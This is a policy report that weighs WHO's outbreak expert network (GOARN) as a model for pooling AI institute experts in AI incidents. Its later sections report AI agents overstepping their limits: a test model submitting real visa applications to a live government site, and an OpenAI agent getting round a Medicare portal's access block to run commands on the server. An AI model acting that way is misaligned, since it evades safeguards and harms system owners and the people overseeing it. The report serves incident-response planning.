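# The WHO Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network as a model for pooling AI crisis experts

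## The WHO outbreak network and the AI institutes

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is an association of more than 310 institutions that lend experts to countries facing an outbreak or another public health emergency. Its members include public health agencies, universities, laboratories and charities. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, coordinates them. A health ministry that has too few epidemiologists, or no laboratory able to identify an unfamiliar virus, can ask through WHO for people with the missing skill, and member institutions can release staff who have it for a few weeks. The network has worked this way since April 2000.

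Since 2023 a number of governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. The institutes of nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network. They exchange methods and run tests together, but the network's published aims don't include lending staff to one another in an emergency. GOARN has a quarter of a century of experience with that kind of lending. Its example could also mislead, because the company that built an AI system (the developer) usually holds both the model and the logs of what the model did, while no company owns a virus. Anyone who wants to copy GOARN for AI incidents therefore has to check each of its practices separately, as some may not suit AI.

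### How GOARN began

Controlling the international spread of disease has been one of WHO's core functions since 1948, and WHO has always relied on outside laboratories and specialists to do it. By the late 1990s, poor coordination was a bigger problem than a shortage of willing helpers. Many organisations sent teams to the same emergency with nobody coordinating them, according to WHO's news release *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues, 2014) describes the earlier operations as "sometimes chaotic and fragmented" and adds that news of outbreaks had begun to travel faster than anyone could verify it.

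WHO staff drafted a framework for a global network of technical institutions and presented it at a meeting in Geneva on 26–28 April 2000. The 121 attendees represented 67 institutions. They agreed that no single institution had all the capacity that outbreaks required, and founded GOARN on that principle, with WHO as coordinator.

The principle contains two claims. The first is that outbreaks were too many and too scattered for any one organisation to cover. The second is that a single outbreak may need clinicians, laboratory scientists, specialists in hospital infection and people who know how to talk to frightened residents, and few institutions employ all of them. An AI institute could face the second problem long before the first, since one unusual incident may call for skills that nobody on its staff has.

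GOARN's partners can supply equipment and methods as well as people. During the network's first large response, to an Ebola outbreak in Gulu, Uganda, in October 2000, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up a field laboratory in one of the town's two main hospitals and diagnosed suspected patients there. Five years later, during an outbreak of the related Marburg virus in Angola, Canada's public health agency ran a mobile laboratory at the epicentre while CDC ran another, using a different method, in the capital. Having two laboratories also gave Angola an independent check on the work of each. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the two sets of results agreed closely.

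### Partners, support team and committee

Only institutions can join GOARN. An epidemiologist can take part if her employer is a partner institution and agrees to release her for the work. The network therefore has no reserve of experts of its own and can deploy only those whom several hundred employers can spare at the time. Each partner names a focal point, who receives requests from WHO and puts forward suitable colleagues.

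The Operational Support Team runs the network from day to day. It consists of WHO staff in Geneva, who work with counterparts in WHO's six regional offices to circulate requests, gather offers and coordinate missions. The Steering Committee sits above the team and, according to GOARN, consists of 21 partner institutions. It approves the work plan, admits new members, oversees working groups and speaks for the network at public events, but it does not choose who goes to an outbreak. In the early years the committee also reviewed the results of individual field missions. Mackenzie and colleagues write that it turned mainly to advising on the network's development as missions multiplied and money for frequent meetings ran short.

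The experts sent on a mission have no authority over the host country. All missions in the period that Mackenzie and colleagues cover began with an invitation or request from the affected state, and the experts' terms of reference were negotiated with its health authorities beforehand. The experts work beside national officials and WHO incident managers. An outside epidemiologist may trace the chain of infection to a hospital ward and recommend closing it, but the ministry or the hospital decides whether to do so.

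GOARN does not supply staff in bulk, such as nurses to fill a country's wards. WHO says the network has moved away from sending large international teams covering every field and towards sending the few specialists a country lacks. Mike Ryan went to Uganda for the Ebola response in 2000 and returned for another in 2025, when he was head of WHO's emergencies programme. He said that by then the Ugandan health ministry was leading, with WHO and GOARN partners in support.

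### How much help the network has given

*Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) gives the fullest count of GOARN deployments. Salmon and Effler used the network's internal database and checked duplicate entries by hand. From its founding to 31 December 2024, GOARN deployed 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries, areas and territories, for about 121,000 person-days.

Other publications give figures that do not match.

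| Account | Period | Operations | Countries or areas | Experts | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackenzie and colleagues | first 13 years | 137 | 79 | no total | 153 institutions, 37 networks |
| WHO | to April 2025 | over 175 | 114 | over 3,645 | over 310 |
| Salmon and Effler | to end of 2024 | 184 | 118 | 3,635 | over 310 |

The gap between the first row and the others is mostly growth, but the gap between the last two is harder to explain. Ten more experts could have been deployed in the first months of 2025, but the number of operations cannot have fallen, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of an operation or a country, or on data that were not equally up to date. The differences are small, and Salmon and Effler's figures are better to use because they state their dates and method.

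These totals work out to an average of about twenty experts per operation and 33 days per stay. On an average day over those years, GOARN had about thirteen people in the field worldwide. This is mildly encouraging for an AI counterpart, since a pool can evidently be useful without being large.

The number of experts per operation varied widely around these averages, as shown by the more detailed records that Salmon and Effler give for WHO's Western Pacific Region, which runs from China and Japan to Australia and the Pacific islands. Most operations there involved fewer than ten experts, and the response to a cholera outbreak in the Philippines in 2012 involved two. A rare emergency needed many times more. The region's response to SARS, the new respiratory disease of 2003, involved 78.

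Deployments were also spread unevenly across skills. Of the 408 deployments to, from or within the region, 204 were for epidemiology and surveillance, followed by 53 for laboratory work. Singapore sent experts on 26 missions and received five, while China sent six and received 65, so help did not simply flow from rich countries to poor ones. WHO supplied experts as well as coordinating them. Its own offices and the GOARN secretariat accounted for 69 of the 408 deployments, about one in six. A coordinating body for AI institutes could not supply such a share if it had no experts of its own.

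All of these numbers measure activity rather than how many infections or deaths the experts prevented. They also come largely from insiders. Salmon works for WHO's regional office, Mackenzie is a former chair of the Steering Committee, and Drury is a former manager of the network. Those ties don't give us reason to doubt the counts, but they do make other evidence desirable before concluding that the deployments worked.

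### The AI institutes' network

The AI institutes began to cooperate formally much more recently. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington research institute CSIS, then US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network of them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and technical experts from the members first met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November. The network had the same ten members then as it has today: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes the US Commerce Department's stated purpose for the meeting, which was to agree on priorities and begin "knowledge sharing on AI safety".

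At San Francisco, the delegates presented a joint test of AI models in several languages, the first of its kind. They also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The joint test matters more than the money for pooling crisis experts, because institutes that have run the same test and argued over why their results differ have some grounds for trusting each other's evaluators later.

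In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a return to the science of measurement and describes the coordinator's task as helping to shape that work.

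*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. It explains to outside organisations that test AI models how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance, as well as what logs to keep. Three members also published their own papers alongside it. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but would hold back material that could help an attacker, such as datasets on biological weapons or details of techniques for defeating safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise to ask which decision the work will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.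 An institute responding to an incident would have to set similar priorities in less time.

None of this amounts to a crisis role. The network's official descriptions from 2025 and 2026 cover measuring and evaluating AI, but include no duty to respond to an incident, no list of people on call and no procedure for one member to ask another for help. Its coordinator, the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar mandate and describes itself as a research organisation that works "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". The network does have some of what a response would need, chiefly common methods and specialists who know one another. But GOARN's founders also started from existing contacts between willing institutions, and concluded that contacts were not enough.

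The other difference is size. DSIT, the British science and technology department that includes the UK institute, reports in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls the institute the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks. If that is right, the other nine members have smaller teams and less funding. GOARN can spread a request across more than 310 partners, so one refusal hardly matters. The AI network has only ten members, one of them much bigger than most, so a refusal from the UK institute could leave a request unanswered. The institute's technical staff also have other work, and if it could spare one in twenty, it would be lending about five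 people.

The United States has been doing more on incidents than the network has, but only at the national level. Its AI institute, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI). In October 2026, the institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) break out of the limits set for them during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices range from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting to the government.

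Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force is designing the channel developers will use to report such incidents to federal officials. This national channel could one day supply reports to an international one, but at present it gives a small institute abroad no claim on American information or staff.

### An incident too large for one institute

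Suppose an AI agent, run by a company in one country, gets into the hospital computer systems of a smaller country whose AI institute has fifteen employees. The health ministry wants to know what the agent did, whether copies of it are still active, and whether the same model will do it again elsewhere. To answer, the institute would need people who can reconstruct events from logs, specialists in computer intrusion, evaluators who can reproduce the behaviour on a test system, and someone who can put precise technical questions to the developer and judge the replies. It would also need enough of these people to work in shifts. Because its staff were hired mainly to run evaluations, the institute might have the evaluators but few of the others.

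The case is invented, but milder versions of it have happened. Hoefer recounts one in which a model that Anthropic was testing had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a live State Department website. In May and August 2026 it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The developer and the affected agency were both American, and Anthropic reported the matter itself. If the website had belonged to a government with a very small AI institute or none at all, that government would have depended on the company's account of events.

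The episode also bears on the objection that AI incidents move too fast for lent experts to help. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that automated attacks and agent failures may outpace human responders. If the harm is over in an hour, an expert who starts work a week later cannot prevent it. But Anthropic disclosed the visa applications only in October, months after the first of them. Stopping an agent may take minutes, while finding out what it did, why, and whether other systems share the fault can take far longer. Borrowed experts seem more likely to help with that slower work than in the first hour, which a country will probably have to manage with the people it already has.

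Some members of the network are not well prepared even for the part they would handle alone. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that Australia intends to handle AI incidents through its general crisis arrangements. It argues that Australia would probably fall back on procedures for cyberattacks, which do not suit the threats or the companies and experts involved. It also says that the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis is China, which is outside the AI institutes' network.

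Access is a further difficulty that extra staff do not remove. A visiting AI evaluator may have no model to examine, whereas a visiting epidemiologist can usually take a fresh sample from a patient. Until October 2026 the US administration was blocking American developers from giving the UK institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to the bdnews24 report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Even the institute with the most people to lend can therefore lose access to the newest systems because of another government's decision.

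### Proposals for a shared response

Proposals for governments to respond to AI emergencies together already exist. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts proposals for international AI bodies into seven models, including "stabilization and emergency response". Little of this has been put into practice. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum drawing on lessons from disaster relief, lists what is missing: a body responsible for coordinating the response to AI incidents, common rules for reporting them, and technical capacity already in place to diagnose and contain the harm.

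The proposal closest to a pool of experts came from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, just before the San Francisco meeting of 2024. *Safer together* suggested that the AI institutes' network could provide a "rapid international response mechanism" by agreeing in advance how members would share data, evaluate a system jointly and reach one another in an emergency. It also suggested that institutes specialise, some of them in incident response, so that each could draw on the others and they would compete less for scarce staff. The paper acknowledged that a country relying on its partners for a critical skill would lose access to it if relations worsened. GOARN is less exposed to this risk because it has many partners to ask for most kinds of expertise, whereas a network of ten specialised institutes might have only one for each.

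AI institutes would need a mandate before any such mechanism could be set up. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should give the institutes formal crisis-response duties, and the money to carry them out, in addition to their advisory work. They reason from history that crises tend to activate existing institutions and seldom produce good new ones in time. They are encouraged by the response to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, when technical experts coordinated informally across borders because the damage was limited enough for politicians not to intervene.

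Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a warning. WHO could declare an emergency and publish plans, but it could not enforce them, and states acted on their own. This weakness matters less for GOARN, because lending an expert to a government that has asked for one requires no enforcement. But a pool of experts would not settle the disputes over blame and origin that Wilkinson and colleagues hold responsible for much of the failure, and an AI incident involving an American or Chinese developer could easily start such a dispute.

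Whether joint action would be worth the trouble is partly an empirical question. In an early attempt to study it, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) drew up a range of severe scenarios, from engineered pathogens to loss of control over an AI system. For each scenario, they asked whether a given government capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how effective the capability would be and what harm it might do to others.

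Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 per cent. A pool of experts would help in many crises but seldom end one by itself. These results cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the researchers' list. The researchers rated each of the 13 themselves, at most twice, and say the ranking is tentative.

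Several writers have used WHO as a model. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) borrow from the International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges states to report certain health events to WHO. They sort AI incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need only information sharing or "capacity support", and those that need no international response. Of the ten incidents they tested, two fell into the middle group, including one in which a platform for AI agents left its database exposed. Capacity support is roughly what GOARN provides in an outbreak, but nobody yet provides it for AI incidents.

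*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes emergency protocols under which several countries could jointly halt the use of a model, suspend risky experiments or freeze flows of money. It cites as a precedent the Emergency Committee under the same treaty, which advises WHO's director-general on whether an event is an international emergency. The October 2026 open letter reported by bdnews24 and backed by about 400 scientists instead asks for a body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents.

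After a committee has declared an emergency or a register has recorded one, the country concerned still has to find people who know what to do. GOARN exists to help with that. None of these proposals uses it as a template, so the comparison between GOARN and a pool of AI experts is this report's, and its flaws should not be held against them.

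## Deciding when to call for help and who may ask

GOARN sends experts only after someone has judged that an outbreak is too much for the people already responding and the affected state has agreed to let outsiders in. The network has a written procedure that runs from the first report of illness to these two decisions. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the procedure took about a week to produce a call for experts. In West Africa in 2014, experts arrived almost as quickly, but the response shrank before the virus had gone, and more than four months passed between the first report and the declaration of an international emergency.

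### From the first report to the request for assistance

WHO staff gather reports of unusual illness from ministries, laboratories, charities and the press, and record those that may need an international response. They then assess how dangerous the disease is, how far it could spread, and whether the country can contain it with the people it has.

If the risk looks serious, GOARN's partners receive an alert. According to Salmon and Effler, WHO, a member state or another health organisation can trigger one, and the usual causes are fast-spreading infections, other international health risks and major natural disasters. The alert warns focal points that WHO may soon want some of their colleagues, which gives them time to find out who is free, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

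The affected state's health authorities then review the situation with WHO and decide which specialists they lack. If they ask for help, the Operational Support Team sends a request for assistance to focal points through the network's online platform. The request describes the outbreak, the expertise needed, and the urgency and probable length of the work, and partners respond with offers.

The procedure therefore involves two requests with similar names. The state gives its consent by sending a request to WHO, and WHO recruits people by sending the partners a request for assistance.

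WHO can shorten this wait by issuing a preliminary call, in which it asks partners to put forward candidates before the state has formally requested any. Candidates send their CVs and available dates as they would for an ordinary request, but nobody travels until the state asks. The search can therefore start while officials are still discussing whether they want outside experts. If the state never asks, focal points will have wasted some hours and some volunteers will have kept dates free unnecessarily, but saving several days in an epidemic justifies that risk.

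### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations, last fully revised in 2005, provide the legal basis. They require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response.

An annex to the treaty reduces the assessment to four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the state must notify WHO. For a few diseases, including smallpox, it must notify WHO regardless of the answers.

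The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, not the first infection, so a country with poor surveillance can meet it months after an outbreak begins. To address this, the Regulations require states to build their ability to detect and assess outbreaks. By November 2014, only 64 states had told WHO that they had done so, while 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not reported. WHO can also act on information from charities, journalists or other governments. It then asks the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply.

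Under Article 13, WHO must help a state respond if the state asks, if necessary by mobilising international teams of experts to work on site. Once WHO has determined that an international emergency exists, it may also offer help that the state has not requested. The state can decline or delay, as China did in 2003 when WHO wanted to send a team to the province where SARS began. WHO can't send people without the state's consent, though it can tell other countries what it knows.

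These rules don't require GOARN to wait for an international emergency. A state can ask for two epidemiologists to help with a local cholera outbreak, and WHO can look for them the same day.

### Équateur in 2018

Example documents in GOARN's manual show how the procedure worked in Équateur, a north-western province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 3 May 2018 the provincial health office reported 21 suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever, 17 of them fatal. Two days later, a health ministry team supported by WHO and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières visited and found five people still ill. The national laboratory in Kinshasa received five samples on 6 May, and two tested positive for Ebola.

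On 8 May the government declared an outbreak and, according to WHO's regional readiness plan (WHO, 2018), formally notified WHO's country office. The alert went out to GOARN's partners the same day. The preliminary call followed on 11 May, eight days after the provincial report and three days after the declaration.

WHO's figures from the evening before showed 32 cases, of which laboratories had confirmed only two. The government had not yet asked for foreign experts, so in its notice to partners (2018) WHO asked for names "pending a formal request for assistance". WHO used planning scenarios to list nine kinds of expertise that the response might need over the next three months, including field epidemiology, clinical care, laboratory work and social anthropology. Candidates had to speak French and be available for at least six weeks.

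A week later, an emergency committee met to consider whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The committee advised that it was not, and the director-general agreed, as WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Equateur)* records. The deployment continued anyway, and by 21 May WHO had 123 people in the field, according to a WHO update reposted by the blog Global & Disaster Medicine. That figure covers WHO's whole deployment, so we can't use it to work out how many came through GOARN.

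WHO's *Ebola virus disease* (2018) reports 39 cases on 13 May, and the number had risen to 53 on 2 June. The outbreak was small compared with 2014's, but we can't credit GOARN with keeping it small. The Congolese ministry had dealt with eight earlier Ebola outbreaks, it had a laboratory that could identify the virus within days, and WHO was preparing to vaccinate patients' contacts. The timetable is better evidence about the procedure, since it shows that two confirmed cases and a willing government were enough to start the search for experts.

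WHO has an office in the country, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for AI. WHO supported the team that visited the patients on 5 May, so it didn't have to wait for the formal notification three days later to learn of the outbreak.

### West Africa in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa also began with a quick response. The first report came on 23 March 2014, and the US CDC had a team in Guinea within a week, according to Frieden and Damon's *Ebola in West Africa* (2015). By mid-April, WHO was coordinating about 65 foreign experts there. *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, a history of the response, notes that WHO had sent an average of only two to five experts to earlier Ebola outbreaks. The number of experts in the field doubled as the virus reached Liberia and Sierra Leone.

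Then fewer patients came to clinics, and by mid-May GOARN's response had wound down. But the virus resurged, and CDC activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July. WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first report. *Overview, Control Strategies, and Lessons Learned in the CDC Response* reports that WHO had counted 28,652 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 11,325 deaths by the end of March 2016. That was far more than in all earlier Ebola outbreaks combined.

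In 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts set up at the request of WHO's governing board, called the delay in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable". Experienced staff in Geneva and in WHO's African office had sent warnings, some after returning from the field. Either the warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not see how serious they were. Médecins Sans Frontières had warned too. WHO itself publicly called the outbreak unprecedented in April 2014, but did not then mobilise an international response.

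The panel found several reasons for the hesitation. Some national authorities at first would not admit that they had cases, or how many. WHO was reluctant to challenge them and worried about the economic damage that a declaration would do. The criticism it had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009 also made it hesitant. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, which made it easier to believe that this one would be too.

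The worry about economic damage was justified. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures that went beyond WHO's advice, and some of these made it harder for staff and supplies to reach the affected region. A government that sees a neighbour treated this way for reporting an outbreak has a reason not to report its own. The panel suggested insurance that would pay countries hit by a health emergency, so that reporting one would cost them less.

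It also criticised the Regulations for letting the director-general declare only a full international emergency or nothing. It proposed an intermediate level that would bring in other countries sooner. States have not created one, and their 2024 amendments to the Regulations instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency".

### Too few experts, or too late a decision?

The Ebola response in the spring of 2014 failed first through a mistaken judgement that the danger had passed, and then through poor handling of warnings that it had not. Specialists knew how to control the disease, and dozens of them were in Guinea within a month of the first report. A longer list of available epidemiologists would have corrected neither mistake, although people who want to build a pool of experts tend to assume that a shortage of experts is the problem.

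By the autumn there was a real shortage of trained staff. *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that GOARN deployed over 900 technical experts to West Africa in total. That is about a quarter of all the experts the network deployed in its first 24 years, if the two counts use the same definitions. According to *CDC's Response to the 2014–2016 Ebola Epidemic*, by Dahl, Kinzer and colleagues, CDC sent about 1,450 people between July 2014 and March 2016. The African Union mobilised nearly 1,000, and the US military sent 3,000 for logistics, training and construction. Even so, Frieden and Damon list having too few trained staff and being unable to add more staff quickly among the main obstacles.

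The earlier delay probably caused much of the later shortage. In CDC's model of the epidemic in Liberia, peak cases roughly tripled with each month that a larger response was put off. Frieden was CDC's director at the time and had reason to favor its model, and nobody could test the estimate by experiment. But when an infection spreads exponentially, delay will have some effect of this kind, and a response that would have been large enough in May could be far too small in August.

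A traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, Nigeria, in July 2014, and CDC had specialists there within 72 hours. They joined a Nigerian operation that drew its leaders and staff from the national polio programme, and CDC helped mobilise 40 Nigerian doctors it had trained. The responders traced more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check on them. Nineteen more people caught the disease before the outbreak ended. Nigeria had advantages that Guinea lacked, above all a single known source and a large trained workforce, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a few outside specialists can be enough if they come at the start and the country has its own people for them to join.

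An AI pool needs agreed criteria for sending experts home as much as for calling them. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake of May 2014 by treating quiet as proof that an incident is over. An agent that has stopped probing a network may have been shut down, or it may have found another way in that nobody is watching.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how the early steps can go wrong when the evidence belongs to a foreign company. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent used an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal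 program files and created a small test file on the server.

This happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The harm was small, but the notifications would have been just as slow in a worse incident.

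Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff opened the email about a day and a half later, during their daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the server on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

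OpenAI had offered in that email to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. The technical briefing took place the same day. The minister responsible said in National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* that officials had no clear understanding of what the agent had done before that briefing.

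The briefing came 96 days after the intrusion. For the first 55 days, as far as the documents show, nobody had noticed it. For the next 29, OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not. The last 12 days passed between the email reaching Australia and the briefing.

Better monitoring would shorten the first of these periods. Albanese said that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A duty to report would shorten the second. OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but it conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. WHO, by contrast, sends out GOARN's preliminary call while most of the facts are still missing.

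The third period is the easiest to shorten. The Regulations oblige each state to name an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Ten AI institutes could exchange duty telephone numbers in an afternoon and give them to the main developers. *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, reports a complaint by Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's had not been. He was right that OpenAI used the wrong address, but Australia had not given developers a better one.

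### Who is the affected party?

In an outbreak, the state that has the patients nearly always has the evidence too. GOARN can therefore treat one government as the party that needs help, consents to it and grants access.

In the Medicare case, different parties held these roles. Australia had suffered the intrusion and held the server, so its staff could examine the weakness and any traces the agent had left. OpenAI held the record of the agent's task, actions and attempts on other sites. Among governments, only the United States, where OpenAI is based, had much power to make the company hand over that record. Other governments also had an interest, because the same agent might have tried their websites.

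Australia's early account shows what this dependence can mean. Marles said in September that the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared to have been "entirely normal". According to the timeline published after the documents were released, the agent had tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Marles may have been counting only successful access. An outside evaluator with the agent's full record could have clarified this in September, but Australia could not have obtained that record by asking other AI institutes.

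It seems best for a pool to count a state as affected if an AI system has harmed its people or systems, or has entered its systems without permission. Any affected state should be able to ask for experts. The developer or its home government would have to commit separately to providing access to the model and the logs.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to report some incidents, and the deadlines are not much longer than the one for reporting disease outbreaks.

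| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | a state to WHO | 24 hours | when the state has assessed the event |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | the developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | when the developer learns that its model was involved |
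| California's SB 53 | the developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | when the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | the developer to the state | 72 hours | when the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The European figures come from a voluntary code that OpenAI and several other developers have signed. The AI Act itself requires only that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents without undue delay.

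If these reporting periods had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, by 17 August under the European rule for cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's. It emailed Australia two weeks after the latest of these dates. But probably none of these laws would have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this greatly raises such a risk. New York's law follows California's closely. The European rules protect people in the EU, and it's doubtful whether reading some program files on a statistics server would count as serious harm even there.

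A wider definition would still have left Australia uninformed, because the reports go to authorities in the EU, California or New York. None of the three laws obliges a developer to tell a foreign government that its systems have been entered. The EU's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, come closest to GOARN's arrangement. They require reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened, but not to governments outside the EU. Australia plans its own law. The Insider, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that a government task force is looking for gaps in the reporting rules, and that officials think OpenAI is unlikely to have broken any existing law.

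State authorities that receive developers' reports also differ from WHO in that they may penalise whoever reports, whereas WHO can offer help but has no power to fine anybody. The Australian inquiry, for example, was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Affected countries in 2014 feared travel bans, and companies have similar reasons to delay reporting. This is a reason to keep the channel for requesting experts separate from the one that leads to enforcement, so that a company can ask for help without the request counting as an admission of fault. Reporting should still not carry immunity, because a careless company could then escape responsibility simply by making a report.

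### Three possible triggers

An AI pool could copy GOARN and wait for a state to ask. This secures the state's consent, which matters because few governments would want foreign evaluators inside their health systems uninvited, and few institutes would want to send them. A state that asks also has to say which skills it lacks, which makes it more likely that the right people come. But a state can't ask for help with something it hasn't heard of, and Australia heard nothing for 84 days. A state that does know may still prefer to keep the matter private at first. The tabled documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

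A developer's request would remove the first of these problems, because the developer often knows before anyone else. GOARN has no equivalent, because a virus has no developer to make the request. OpenAI could have contacted the AI institutes' network on 12 August, and the network could have told it whom to approach in Canberra. But the company under investigation would then decide when the investigation begins and perhaps who takes part. It would also be using publicly paid experts for work it can afford to buy.

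A developer should therefore be able to trigger an alert, and should be expected to provide evidence, but should not be able to send experts into another country's systems. If an incident stays inside the developer's own computers and harms nobody else, the developer is the host, and its agreement and that of its home government together take the place of the state consent that GOARN relies on.

The remaining option is to agree beforehand on a threshold that would trigger action whether or not anybody had asked for help. The four questions in the International Health Regulations are a good model because officials can answer them with incomplete information. For an AI incident, officials might ask whether a system acted without permission outside its developer's control, whether other copies or models could do the same, whether the affected party is in another country, and whether that party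 lacks the skills to investigate. Answering yes to two of these would trigger an alert. The Medicare case would have met the first three criteria as soon as OpenAI understood what its agent had done, but it would not have met a threshold based on deaths or financial losses.

One weakness of thresholds is that the developer would often answer the questions itself, and the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel thought it unacceptable to rely on states' own assessments of their preparedness. The AI institutes would need a way to check the answers, such as the right to examine a sample of the incidents a developer had decided not to report. Another weakness is false alarms. WHO's embarrassment over influenza in 2009 made it slower to respond to Ebola in 2014, and ten small institutes that received an alert every week would soon stop reading them.

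Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger only an alert to the ten institutes and, in serious cases, a preliminary call for offers. These steps would waste little effort if the incident proved minor. Sending people would still require a request from the affected state, so alerts may be much more common than missions, which would be appropriate.

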